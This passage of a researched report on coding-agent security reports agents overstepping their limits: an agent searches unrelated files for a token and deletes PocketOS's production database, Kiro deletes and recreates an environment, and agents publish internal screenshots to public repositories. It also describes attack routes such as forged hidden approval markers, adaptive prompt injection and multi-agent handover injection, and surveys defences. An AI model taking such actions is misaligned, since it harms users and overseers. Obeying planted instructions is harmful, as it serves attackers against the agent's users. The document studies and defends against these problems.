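The 1,519 messages that projects write for their own agents could become a new route for attackers. Some projects have several agents working on the same issues and coordinate them through hidden comments. In the aidevops project, an agent posts a hidden claim with its name and the time before taking on an issue. It waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim does the work. In another project, a script reads a hidden marker to decide which Copilot agent should handle an issue.

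These markers are plain text, so anyone who can comment on the issue can post a copy. An outsider might forge a claim to keep agents away from a bug report, or an approval to get a change accepted. Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers in ten projects that record an approval, a change's readiness to merge or a bypassed check. A forged approval would work much like the fake tool records Choi and colleagues used against review agents, because the agent would follow its usual rules but rely on a false record.

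The forgery would fail if the agent or script checked who posted the marker. GitHub records the author of every comment, so this check should be easy to add, but the researchers did not examine how many projects have it. They found no attack that copied a project's real markers. The note on Microsoft's Agent Framework came closest, but the attacker made up its format.

Between June and September 2026, the rate of such messages rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects using them there rose from 11 to 69. Most of these projects are small, with a median of one star, so a forgery would currently affect few people. It would matter much more if widely used projects relied on such messages without checking who wrote them.

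A filter that removes all hidden text would also break these systems. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only hidden text written by outsiders. For approvals, they suggest a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label. A project that uses a label would also have to stop its triage agent from adding it, since an outsider might trick the agent into doing so.

### Attacks outside the census

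The 43 attacks are a minimum, because the researchers counted only hidden text. They would have missed the issue title used against Cline, or a visible request like the one in GitLost. They also didn't search code, commit messages or instruction files, although instruction files were the most effective route in the GitInject experiments.

The researchers took comments only from GH Archive, which in August 2026 held roughly 2% as many issues as they had collected directly. They found no attacks in comments, but the sample was too small for this to mean much. Their focus on HTML comments was probably a smaller limitation. They also checked the README files of two million popular repositories for other hiding methods, such as invisible characters. Of the 107 repositories with hidden text aimed at agents, 105 used HTML comments. Only four contained attacks, which targeted the agents of people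 visiting the project.

The reviewers also set aside 30 posts with commands aimed at workflows that involve no agent. That is not far below the number of attacks on agents, even though the researchers were not looking for such posts.

Attackers were exploiting conventional workflows during this period. An advisory dated 1 March (Openwall, 2026) describes a campaign called "hackerbot-claw", in which an automated attacker was scanning public repositories for insecure workflows and had already compromised several well-known projects. The advisory describes the attacker as autonomous, but it exploited familiar weaknesses, including `pull_request_target` workflows that ran code from forks, scripts that used outside text without checking it, and workflows that didn't check who had started them. In one case, the attacker opened a pull request that added a malicious command directly to a script.

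An attacker who can scan thousands of repositories automatically may have little reason to target agents. A workflow that runs a stranger's code will do so every time, whereas an agent may refuse. This could be one reason the census found so few attacks on agents, and such attacks might become more common as maintainers fix the easier targets.

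## Harm without an attacker: leaked secrets, published screenshots and deleted systems

Agents can misuse their permissions without anyone attacking them. In 2026, coding agents saved passwords in files that became public, published screenshots of unreleased products and deleted a company's production database, all during ordinary work for their users. A filter for prompt injection would have found nothing, because nobody had planted instructions for the agents to follow.

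The Agents Rule of Two would also have allowed these agents. It lets an unsupervised agent combine access to sensitive systems or data with the power to change things or communicate outward, as long as the agent reads no untrusted input.

### Passwords saved along with a permission

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. If a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file in the project's folder. Some rules cover a group of commands, such as any that run the tests. Others record one exact command, so if the command contains a database password, the settings file will contain it too.

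In November 2026 the security company Apiiro searched GitHub for public copies of this file. It found 104,185, and 1,122 of them held at least one real secret, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Those files contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 server logins and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud. The total rose to 2,539 when Apiiro added older versions of the file, settings that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agents' conversations. Apiiro reproduced the problem with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and attributes it to the Claude Code program rather than the model.

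The settings file is supposed to stay on the developer's computer. When Claude Code creates the file, it adds it to a personal list of files that Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, should ignore. But Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that this list isn't copied with the project. It doesn't protect the file on a second computer, in a folder that later becomes a Git repository, or if somebody has already committed the file (saved it in the project's history). In those cases, anyone who commits all their changes and uploads them to a public project also publishes the settings file.

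Apiiro found secrets in the current settings files of 1,105 repositories, and in 539 of them Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file. This doesn't show that Claude is more careless than a person, because all these projects presumably had someone using Claude Code, so Claude would have co-authored many of their commits anyway. In the other 566 repositories, a person may have committed the file without noticing the secret.

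Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand, since Claude Code tells Git to ignore the ones it creates. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, another security company, checked about 3,000 cases and found that every secret was in a rule with exactly the format the permission prompt uses. Claude Code therefore almost certainly wrote the rules, though this doesn't establish who committed the files.

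### Why scanners missed them, and how many still worked

Two popular secret scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, recognised 564 and 643 of the 1,122 files respectively. A team that ran only gitleaks would have missed 50% of the files, and one that ran only TruffleHog would have missed 43%. Both tools missed the same 215 files. Like GitHub's scanner, they mostly look for known key formats, so they can miss a password that someone chose, which can be an ordinary word in an ordinary command.

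Apiiro did not test whether the credentials worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had. A password in a public file may be out of date or belong to a test database that outsiders cannot reach. Two other searches give a better idea of how many credentials were usable. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes one of them, by the security company Lakera.

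| Search | What it covered | What it found | Credentials that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera, reported April 2026 | About 46,500 npm packages | 428 copies of the settings file | 33 files had live credentials |
| Apiiro, November 2026 | Public files on GitHub, including some older versions | 2,539 secrets | Not tested |
| GitGuardian, November 2026 | Everything uploaded to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 credentials | 5,343 when GitGuardian detected them |

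GitGuardian's total is much larger partly because it includes files that people have since removed. Apiiro also looked at older versions, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The companies may also have defined "secret" differently. About 17% of the credentials GitGuardian counted worked when it found them.

The leaks had already slowed by the time Apiiro published. GitGuardian counted 12,535 in April 2026 and 959 in October, and said it didn't know why the number fell. One possible reason is that fewer developers see the permission prompt. Anthropic now starts most interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews commands. But Cherny agreed with a reader that secrets could leak in auto mode too.

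Putting a password in a command is a common mistake, and a developer working without an agent could easily have typed the same passwords into the same commands. The shell might have saved them, but normally in a history file in the user's home folder, where a commit to the project wouldn't include them, so it was Claude Code's design that allowed them to be published.

GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding the file to the project's own ignore list, which every copy of the project shares. GitLab can also reject any upload that adds a file with that name, even if no scanner would recognise the password in it. This check doesn't cover changes to a file the project already tracks, so teams have to remove existing copies first. Developers can also keep passwords out of the file by storing them separately, so that the saved command only refers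 to them by name.

Removing the file later leaves the password in the project's history and in other people's copies, and only replacing the password makes those copies harmless. GitGuardian found one Cloudflare token in 559 versions of a single published software image.

### Screenshots that reviewers needed to see

When a developer changes how a page looks, reviewers often want a screenshot of the result. GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request through its website, but not from the command line, where coding agents work. An agent that had been told to prove it had fixed a page therefore had no built-in way to attach its screenshot.

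Some agents solved this by uploading the pictures to a public repository. The research group Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images made public this way, from developers at over 300 organisations. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the images showed customers' billing records and unreleased features.

Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 on a test version of Minesweeper. The agent couldn't attach images from the private repository, concluded that they had to be somewhere else, and created a public repository for them. Publishing the images was a way to finish the job, and any reviewer can open a public image. The task as described didn't require the agent to keep them private.

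The agents could do this because they were using the developers' GitHub accounts. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under an employee's username. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to an internal billing screen created such a repository and posted a utility company's billing records there. The security team didn't notice, because the agent ran on the employee's laptop and the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation.

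The workaround also spread. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. In several large organisations, agents had found the tool themselves. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable set of instructions within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

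A person with the same access would probably have made this error rarely, if ever, because they could have dragged the picture into the browser. Most employees would also hesitate before creating a public repository for a customer's bills. But people can be tempted to do the same, since somebody wrote gitshot for this purpose. Human reviewers also saw these pictures, and evidently many either didn't check where the images were stored or didn't mind.

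A credential limited to the project's own repository would have prevented most of these leaks, because the agent could not have created a new repository. A private place to upload images would have removed the agent's reason to look for a workaround. Secret scanners are little help here, because a screenshot of a billing page may not contain a key or password. Glow Labs recommends that security teams configure agents not to work unattended, but this helps only if the person watching notices that the new repository is public.

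### Amazon's Kiro and the December 2025 interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) summarises the Financial Times' report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people's approval to make a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended.

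Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

The two accounts are compatible. The access settings made the deletion possible, but if the Financial Times is right, the agent chose to delete. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error but points out that in this case an agent did. Amazon's reply doesn't discuss the deletion itself. AWS's internal report is not public, and the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a competent engineer with the same information would also have chosen to delete.

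Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. A review would probably have stopped the deletion, whoever proposed it, if the reviewer had understood its effect on the service.

Human control doesn't remove the problem entirely. After several outages of its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon said one had involved an engineer who followed wrong advice from an AI tool. The tool had drawn on an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said none of the outages involved AI-written code.

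### The deleted database at PocketOS

A deletion on 24 April 2026 is better documented. Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found that some credentials didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems.

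The agent had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete storage. In nine seconds, one request erased the production database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. The latest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, so customers arrived the next morning at rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

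When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane treats as a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards and may produce whatever fits the question. The agent's actions are more informative. It used a credential nobody had given it for the task, despite an instruction not to do anything destructive unless asked.

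Crane also blames Railway, claiming that all its tokens had unlimited permissions. Railway, as summarised in Plushcap's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent used a token that covered the whole account, and that customers need more help choosing a suitable scope. This suggests that narrower tokens existed but that customers could easily choose the wrong one.

Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway admitting that deletions through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect immediately, while deletions through its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has now added the same delay to the API.

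An engineer could easily have confused a staging volume with a production one, but would probably have done less harm. They would have been less likely than the agent to search unrelated files for a token while fixing a test login, and more likely to use the website, where the 48-hour delay would have saved the data.

A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion. A delay on deletions through the API, or backups stored elsewhere, would have made the data much easier to recover. Some database tools now check for agents. Prisma, for example, blocks its most destructive commands when it detects that an agent is running them, until a person consents. Prisma considers this check insufficient, and it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because the agent sent its request straight to the hosting company.

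Limiting an agent's credentials doesn't prevent every accidental deletion. In September 2026, a developer told Claude Code to repair copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to other locations. While cleaning up, Claude followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 of the original files in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The only source for the incident is a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but the error is plausible, and a person could have made it with a careless clean-up script. Denying the agent write access to the originals would have prevented the deletion, and a copy on another machine would have let the developer restore the files.

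### Do agents make more mistakes than people?

The closest thing to a measured comparison of work done with and without AI is for leaked secrets. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code's help exposed a secret, compared with 1.5% of commits across public GitHub (Security Ledger, 2026). The 1.5% includes commits made with AI, so the rate for people working alone is probably slightly lower if other AI tools leak secrets at a similar rate to Claude Code.

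This still doesn't mean that Claude Code doubles a developer's risk. Its users may be less experienced, or build more software that needs keys to outside services. Commits written with an agent may also be longer, and so more likely to include a secret. A fair test would compare the same developers on similar tasks, with and without the agent, and count leaks per line as well as per commit.

People were leaking secrets in large numbers before agents arrived. GitGuardian's latest annual count found 28.64 million hard-coded credentials in public GitHub repositories, up 34% in a year, according to TFiR. The 31,088 from Claude Code's settings file are equal to about 0.1% of that total. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that internal repositories are six times more likely than public ones to contain such credentials, so public counts miss much of the problem.

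There is no comparable rate for outages and deletions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, but it gave no figures. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells data-security products, collects 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. That count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely. Agents' failures are also more likely to make the news than an employee's accidental deletion, which a company may never disclose.

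To compare agents with people, a company would need to record how many changes each made to similar systems with similar permissions, how many of those changes went wrong, and how much damage each failure did. An agent with the same error rate as a person will still cause about ten times as many incidents if it makes ten times as many changes.

Companies that give each agent its own identity, as Google does, could get much of this information from their logs. This is harder when agents work through their users' accounts, as in the screenshot leaks, because the logs may show only the employee's name.

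## Limiting what an agent can read, reach and change

Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS and most of the published screenshots, and they would have reduced the damage from nearly every attack described so far. The best-known proposal for deciding what to withhold is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Under this rule, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these three capabilities in one session:

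- It can process untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a label or a server.

A session here means a run with a single context window, the text available to the model. An agent that needs all three capabilities must start a new session with a fresh context or work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

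The rule blocks attacks that depend on all three capabilities. The GitLost attack, for example, needed all three, so removing any one of them would have stopped the leak. Meta also lets an agent switch from one pair of capabilities to another during a session. It might browse the internet first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be permanent because anything an attacker planted is still in the context.

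Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, and Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed it as an improvement.

### Which pair suits each job

Meta works through one engineering example, an internal coding agent. Applied to the four jobs, the rule gives roughly these results:

| Job | Capabilities it can keep | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent on a public project | Untrusted input, changes | Secrets and private code |
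| Review agent for outsiders' changes | Untrusted input, comments | Secrets, private code and merging |
| Incident agent | Untrusted input, sensitive access | Applying its own fixes |
| Task agent for colleagues' tickets | Sensitive access, changes | Text from outside the team |
| Task agent for strangers' issues | Untrusted input, proposed changes | Everything that the public can't see |

The triage agent doesn't strictly satisfy the rule if it can read the key used to access the model, because that key is also a secret. A separate program has to hold the key where the agent can't read it, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows.

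An incident agent could keep the power to apply fixes if a tool like AIOpsShield first removed outsiders' words from the telemetry. Similarly, Meta's internal coding agent can reach and change production systems, but a filter checks who wrote each piece of data before the agent sees it, and people review the items that the filter wrongly blocks. Filtering out outsiders' text thoroughly is hard because a colleague's ticket may quote a customer's email, and a coding agent often needs to read the documentation of packages that strangers wrote.

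### Three objections to the rule

The diagram that accompanied the rule marked every pair of capabilities as "safe". Willison soon pointed out, in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm together, even without private data. The documentation bot that Microsoft observed is an example. An agent can also do harm without untrusted input, as the one at PocketOS did. One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism and described the rule as a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection. Meta's text already excluded agents' own mistakes and less serious outcomes such as misinformation. A review agent's false approval would presumably count as misinformation, but it can have serious consequences if somebody merges the code.

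The rule also applies to one session at a time, while an attack can pass through several. Cline's triage workflow couldn't reach the publishing tokens, and outsiders couldn't start the release workflow, but the shared cache connected the two. Add-ons cause a similar problem within a single agent. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend a coding assistant. An agent has the combined capabilities of every skill installed. One skill that reads credentials and another that contacts websites may each look acceptable, but an agent with both can send credentials out. Teams therefore have to apply the rule to the whole agent, and to any other agents that pass it text.

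Some jobs need all three capabilities. An incident agent that repairs a service overnight has to read telemetry, reach production systems and change them. Meta acknowledges that background jobs like this fit the rule badly, because asking for approval may be disruptive or ineffective. Here, designers can try to control how information moves inside the agent instead of removing a capability.

### Separating the reader from the actor

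*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
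|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong action picked, if the attacker wrote the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content that goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about their own document |
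| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program handles the outside text | Change the data inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

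CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the most developed version of the fifth design. Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarise a failed build and email the summary to the team lead:

1. A planning model sees the developer's request and a description of the tools, but not the build log. It writes a short program that fetches the log, has it summarised and sends the email.
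2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It gives the log to a second model that has no tools, and stores that model's summary in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can check the values against a policy, for instance that private data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

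An instruction hidden in the log can ruin the summary but can't add a second recipient, because the planning model finishes writing the program before any model reads the log.

An attacker still has some influence. If the program includes a choice, such as restarting a service when the log looks serious, the log can affect which branch the program takes. Untrusted content can also do harm without making the agent take any new action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which a dual-LLM agent uses private notes to answer an email. The sender's hidden instruction makes the reading model copy the notes into the reply, which the agent then sends as planned. A policy that tracks private data would stop this, but it would also block a legitimate reply, because any reply that uses the notes counts as private.

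### When one secured agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents and secured each with CaMeL, using GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent was asked to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. It got the data from a database agent, had it summarised, and included the summary in its request to a notification agent. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

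The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the notification agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so its planning model read the instruction and added the email to its program. The private data got out even though each agent had followed its own rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In October 2026 they tried 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the two channels. The 0.2% is an average over a general test suite, so it is weak evidence about a system in which agents routinely pass on what strangers wrote. The kind of handover that failed could occur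 in a software team when a triage agent's summary of an issue becomes a coding agent's assignment.

### Passing on only what can't carry an instruction

A bug-fixing agent can't plan a repair without knowing what is wrong, so it needs more than a variable whose contents it can't see. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reading agent pass on only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, because these can't express a new instruction.

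In their bug-fixing design, the reading agent studies a stranger's bug report and a copy of the code. It returns a bug type chosen from a list, an estimate of how large the fix will be, and the file and line numbers to look at. A planning agent uses this and a clean copy of the code to write three possible repair plans. A judge that has seen the bug report picks one, but it can return only the plan's number. The agent that edits the code never sees any of the report's text.

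Jacob and colleagues exclude reports that are simply false. That leaves a gap for software teams, because a stranger could report a working security check as a bug and get the reading agent to point to its exact lines. The agent that makes the repair would have no injected instruction to follow, but it might still weaken the check, so somebody would have to review the change.

### The cost in completed tasks

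Agents usually finish fewer tasks with separation than without it. The table compares models' success on ordinary tasks with and without separation, in tests from July and October 2026. The first, fifth and sixth comparisons come from *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Peters-Gill and colleagues.

| Protection | Tasks | Model | Completed without it | Completed with it |
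|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Office work, banking and travel | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | Managing industrial equipment | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% |
| CaMeL on each agent | Managing industrial equipment | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% |
| CaMeL on each agent | Managing industrial equipment | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% |
| Strict separation | Fixing bugs from issues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 0% |
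| Short hints only | Fixing bugs from issues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% |

The small loss for GPT-5.5 suggests that better models can write better plans, though Claude Fable 5 lost about as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so their figures measure only the loss from planning in advance. Policies can add a lot to that loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with policies switched on, CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 workplace-chat tasks and a comparable system fell from 15 to 8.

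In *SPA* (2026), an agent that plans before it reads completed 53.0% of tasks without policies and 29.0% with them. About half of all runs ended because a check blocked outside text from reaching a sensitive tool. The policies stopped four attacks out of 949, since planning in advance had already prevented the rest. All four occurred in a system that moves money, where stopping them could still justify the drop in completed tasks. The policies would be harder to justify for an agent that sorts bug reports.

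Planning in advance suits engineering work particularly badly. Someone who is debugging runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to try next. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data. Strict separation failed completely at bug fixing because the agent that could edit the code never learned what the bug was.

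Hu and colleagues tried a compromise in which one agent reads the issue but can't act. At each step, it may send the acting agent a hint of up to 100 characters, which a detector checks for prompt injection. They reasoned that a useful pointer can be short, while an instruction that persuades a recent model to misbehave usually has to be long. The acting agent fixed as many bugs as an unprotected one and resisted all of the standard attacks, but cost about twice as much to run.

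The researchers then attacked their own design. They optimised short malicious hints and got the reading agent to forward them word for word every time. The attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. None of the 11 worked when the researchers repeated each one five times, so chance played a part. But an attacker can also repeat an attack, and this design, unlike CaMeL, offers no guarantee.

Other work suggests that the loss in completed tasks depends on what happens after a check blocks something. The agent in *APPA* (2026) receives a suggested remedy or continues the blocked work in a separate branch. In one test, it completed only 35.0% of tasks without the remedies and 56.5% without the branches, although no attack succeeded in either case. In *Environment Steering* (2026), controls on data flow raised the average completion rate on AgentDojo by 12.7 points and lowered the attack success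 rate by 23.7 points. This may be partly because planted instructions distract an unprotected agent from its work. For one model, though, the policies blocked some safe actions. According to *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), teams can also reduce this loss by giving sensitive tools to only a few agents, so that the others can work with fewer restrictions.

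### How far better models remove the need

Models have become much harder to hijack with familiar attacks. In the October 2026 tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, with no added protection, 36.1% of attacks worked on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and none of the 949 on GPT-5.5. *APPA* leaves out AgentDojo because the leading models already resist its standard attacks. But these results are not enough to justify buying a newer model and skipping the redesign.

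But those attacks were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences used special prompts, extra training, filters or hidden test signals, and for most of them the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers wrote programs that revised each attack according to how the defence responded, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

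Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses that mark or repeat the trusted instructions. These had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but over 95% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Against a model trained specifically to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a group of human attackers succeeded every time. The researchers assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and in some tests gave them the filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not have. Their results are better evidence that fixed tests exaggerate safety than of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

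A large public competition gives a better idea of what people can do by hand. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attack attempts by 464 participants against 13 models, most of them from late 2025. An attack succeeded if the agent did something harmful and its final answer showed no sign of it. This happened 8,648 times, at least once with every model. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against coding agents it averaged 2.5%, lower than against agents for other work.

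The participants had some advantages over a real attacker, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they got only one turn per attempt. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning mode off. The rates therefore don't predict how often an attack on a particular project would work.

Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk on a public project, because an attacker can try again with almost no effort. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 139 attempts and a 95% chance after about 600. At a success rate of 8.5%, the attacker would reach a 50% chance after eight attempts.

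Real attempts aren't independent in this way. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so an attacker's odds might be close to zero on one task and much better than 0.5% on another. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts for every model, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Maintainers would probably notice 139 strange issues, but they wouldn't see an attacker practising on a private copy of the workflow.

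An attack's success depends on the type of job as well as the model. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues ran a non-adaptive attack in which bug reports included a request to create or delete a file. GPT-5.2 carried out the request in 97% of cases. As in GitLost, the request looked like part of the job, since creating a file is normal in a code repository.

### Redesigning an issue-labelling job

Labelling new issues is a good job to redesign because the only useful output is a label. Suppose a public project starts with an agent like Cline's. The agent has a shell, the workflow holds a cloud key and a publishing token, and the repository token can change code. A stranger who deceives the agent can run programs, steal credentials, alter the project or have an issue mislabelled.

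1. The maintainers remove the shell, along with the tools for writing files and browsing the web. The agent can no longer install a stranger's package. It may still be able to read a credential from a file and post it in a comment, and it can misuse whatever GitHub tools it has left.
2. They take the secrets out of the workflow. The cloud key and publishing token move to workflows that outsiders can't start or influence, and a separate program holds the model key. An attacker can now steal only the repository token, which expires soon after the run. Until then, they can use it to change code or edit issues.
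3. They make the token read-only and limit it to this repository. A thief would gain nothing, since anyone can read a public project. The agent can't post or change anything either, so the remaining danger is its answer. If another program publishes or executes that answer, it could publish a malicious link or run a stranger's command. The agent also can't label issues any more, and the last two steps restore this.
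4. They restrict the answer to a fixed list, such as "bug", "feature", "question" and "documentation". A conventional program discards anything else, so the answer can't contain a link or a command. The attacker can still choose the label, and a careless script could still apply it to the wrong issue.
5. A separate script applies the label, using a token that can write to issues but not to code. It gets the issue's number from GitHub instead of from the model, so a stranger can't relabel other people's issues, as they could in Google's example workflow. The attacker can now get only a wrong label on their own issue.

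The attacker can also make the agent refuse to answer, or can increase the project's bill by filing many long issues. Limiting the number and length of runs would contain the cost.

A wrong label does little harm if people treat it as a suggestion. The attacker gains about as much as they would by giving the issue a misleading title, and a maintainer can correct the label in seconds. A wrong label could do much more harm if it started another workflow, assigned a coding agent or counted as an approval, so the list of labels the agent can apply should leave out any that do these things.

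With this design, triage can also follow the rule of thumb that David C relayed. The agent has no more access than the stranger, and the script applies the labels without ever reading the issue.

The project loses some useful functions. The agent can't ask the reporter for missing details or write a summary. It also can't look for duplicates without reading issues from other strangers, any of which might contain an attack. A separate model could compare two issues at a time and answer only yes or no, as in the map-reduce design, so that a malicious issue could affect only its own comparisons.

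The same method protects the other jobs less well. A review agent could return a verdict from a fixed list, but a false "no problems found" is much more dangerous than a wrong label. An incident agent can choose from a list of approved repairs, as Google's does, though an attacker may still get it to choose a harmful one. A task agent has to write code, which can't be chosen from a short list.

### Official advice and common practice

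Government specialists broadly agree with this approach. David C, in advice for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also recommended limiting what a deceived model could do. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of the British and American governments' AI institutes, recommend designs that separate untrusted input from the control of an agent's actions.

Many projects do not work this way. Wang and colleagues found that maintainers rarely add guards of their own and that many copy vendors' examples, including their flaws. Safer defaults and examples would therefore probably protect more projects than further advice to maintainers.

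## Human approval of what agents do

Under the Agents Rule of Two, an agent may have all three capabilities if a person supervises it. Vendors often rely on the same safeguard. After Guan reported the attack on Anthropic's review action, for example, Anthropic recommended that a maintainer approve each run for outside contributors. How much this protects a team depends on when the person decides and what they can see then. It also depends on how often the agent asks, because people stop reading a question they have answered many times.

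### Three points at which a person can decide

| When the person decides | What they can catch | What they will miss | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent runs | Visible attacks, and requests nobody should carry out | Hidden text and the agent's own mistakes | The job waits until someone has read the request |
| Before a risky action | Deletions, uploads and unfamiliar software, whatever caused them | Harm through actions that need no approval | The agent stops in the middle of its task, perhaps many times |
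| Before merging or deployment | Flawed or malicious code | Anything the agent already did during the run | The finished change waits for a reviewer |

When Copilot's coding agent pushes a change, GitHub does not run the project's workflows until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub advises that person to inspect the change first, especially any edits to workflow files. Maintainers can turn this requirement off. Requiring approval before a run starts suits triage badly, because a maintainer who has read an issue closely enough to approve the run could already have labelled it.

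People can approve individual actions only if they are present, and an agent in a GitHub workflow usually runs unattended. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code by default prevent an unattended agent from taking an action that needs approval unless someone allowed it in advance. The maintainers therefore decide what to allow when they write the configuration, before they have seen the issue that the agent will read.

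Review before merging can keep a bad change from reaching users, but it can't undo what the agent did while running. In the thefts from Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the agents had already posted the credentials by then. Review can also be slow, as LinearB found when it measured how long agents' changes wait for a reviewer.

### How carefully people read permission prompts

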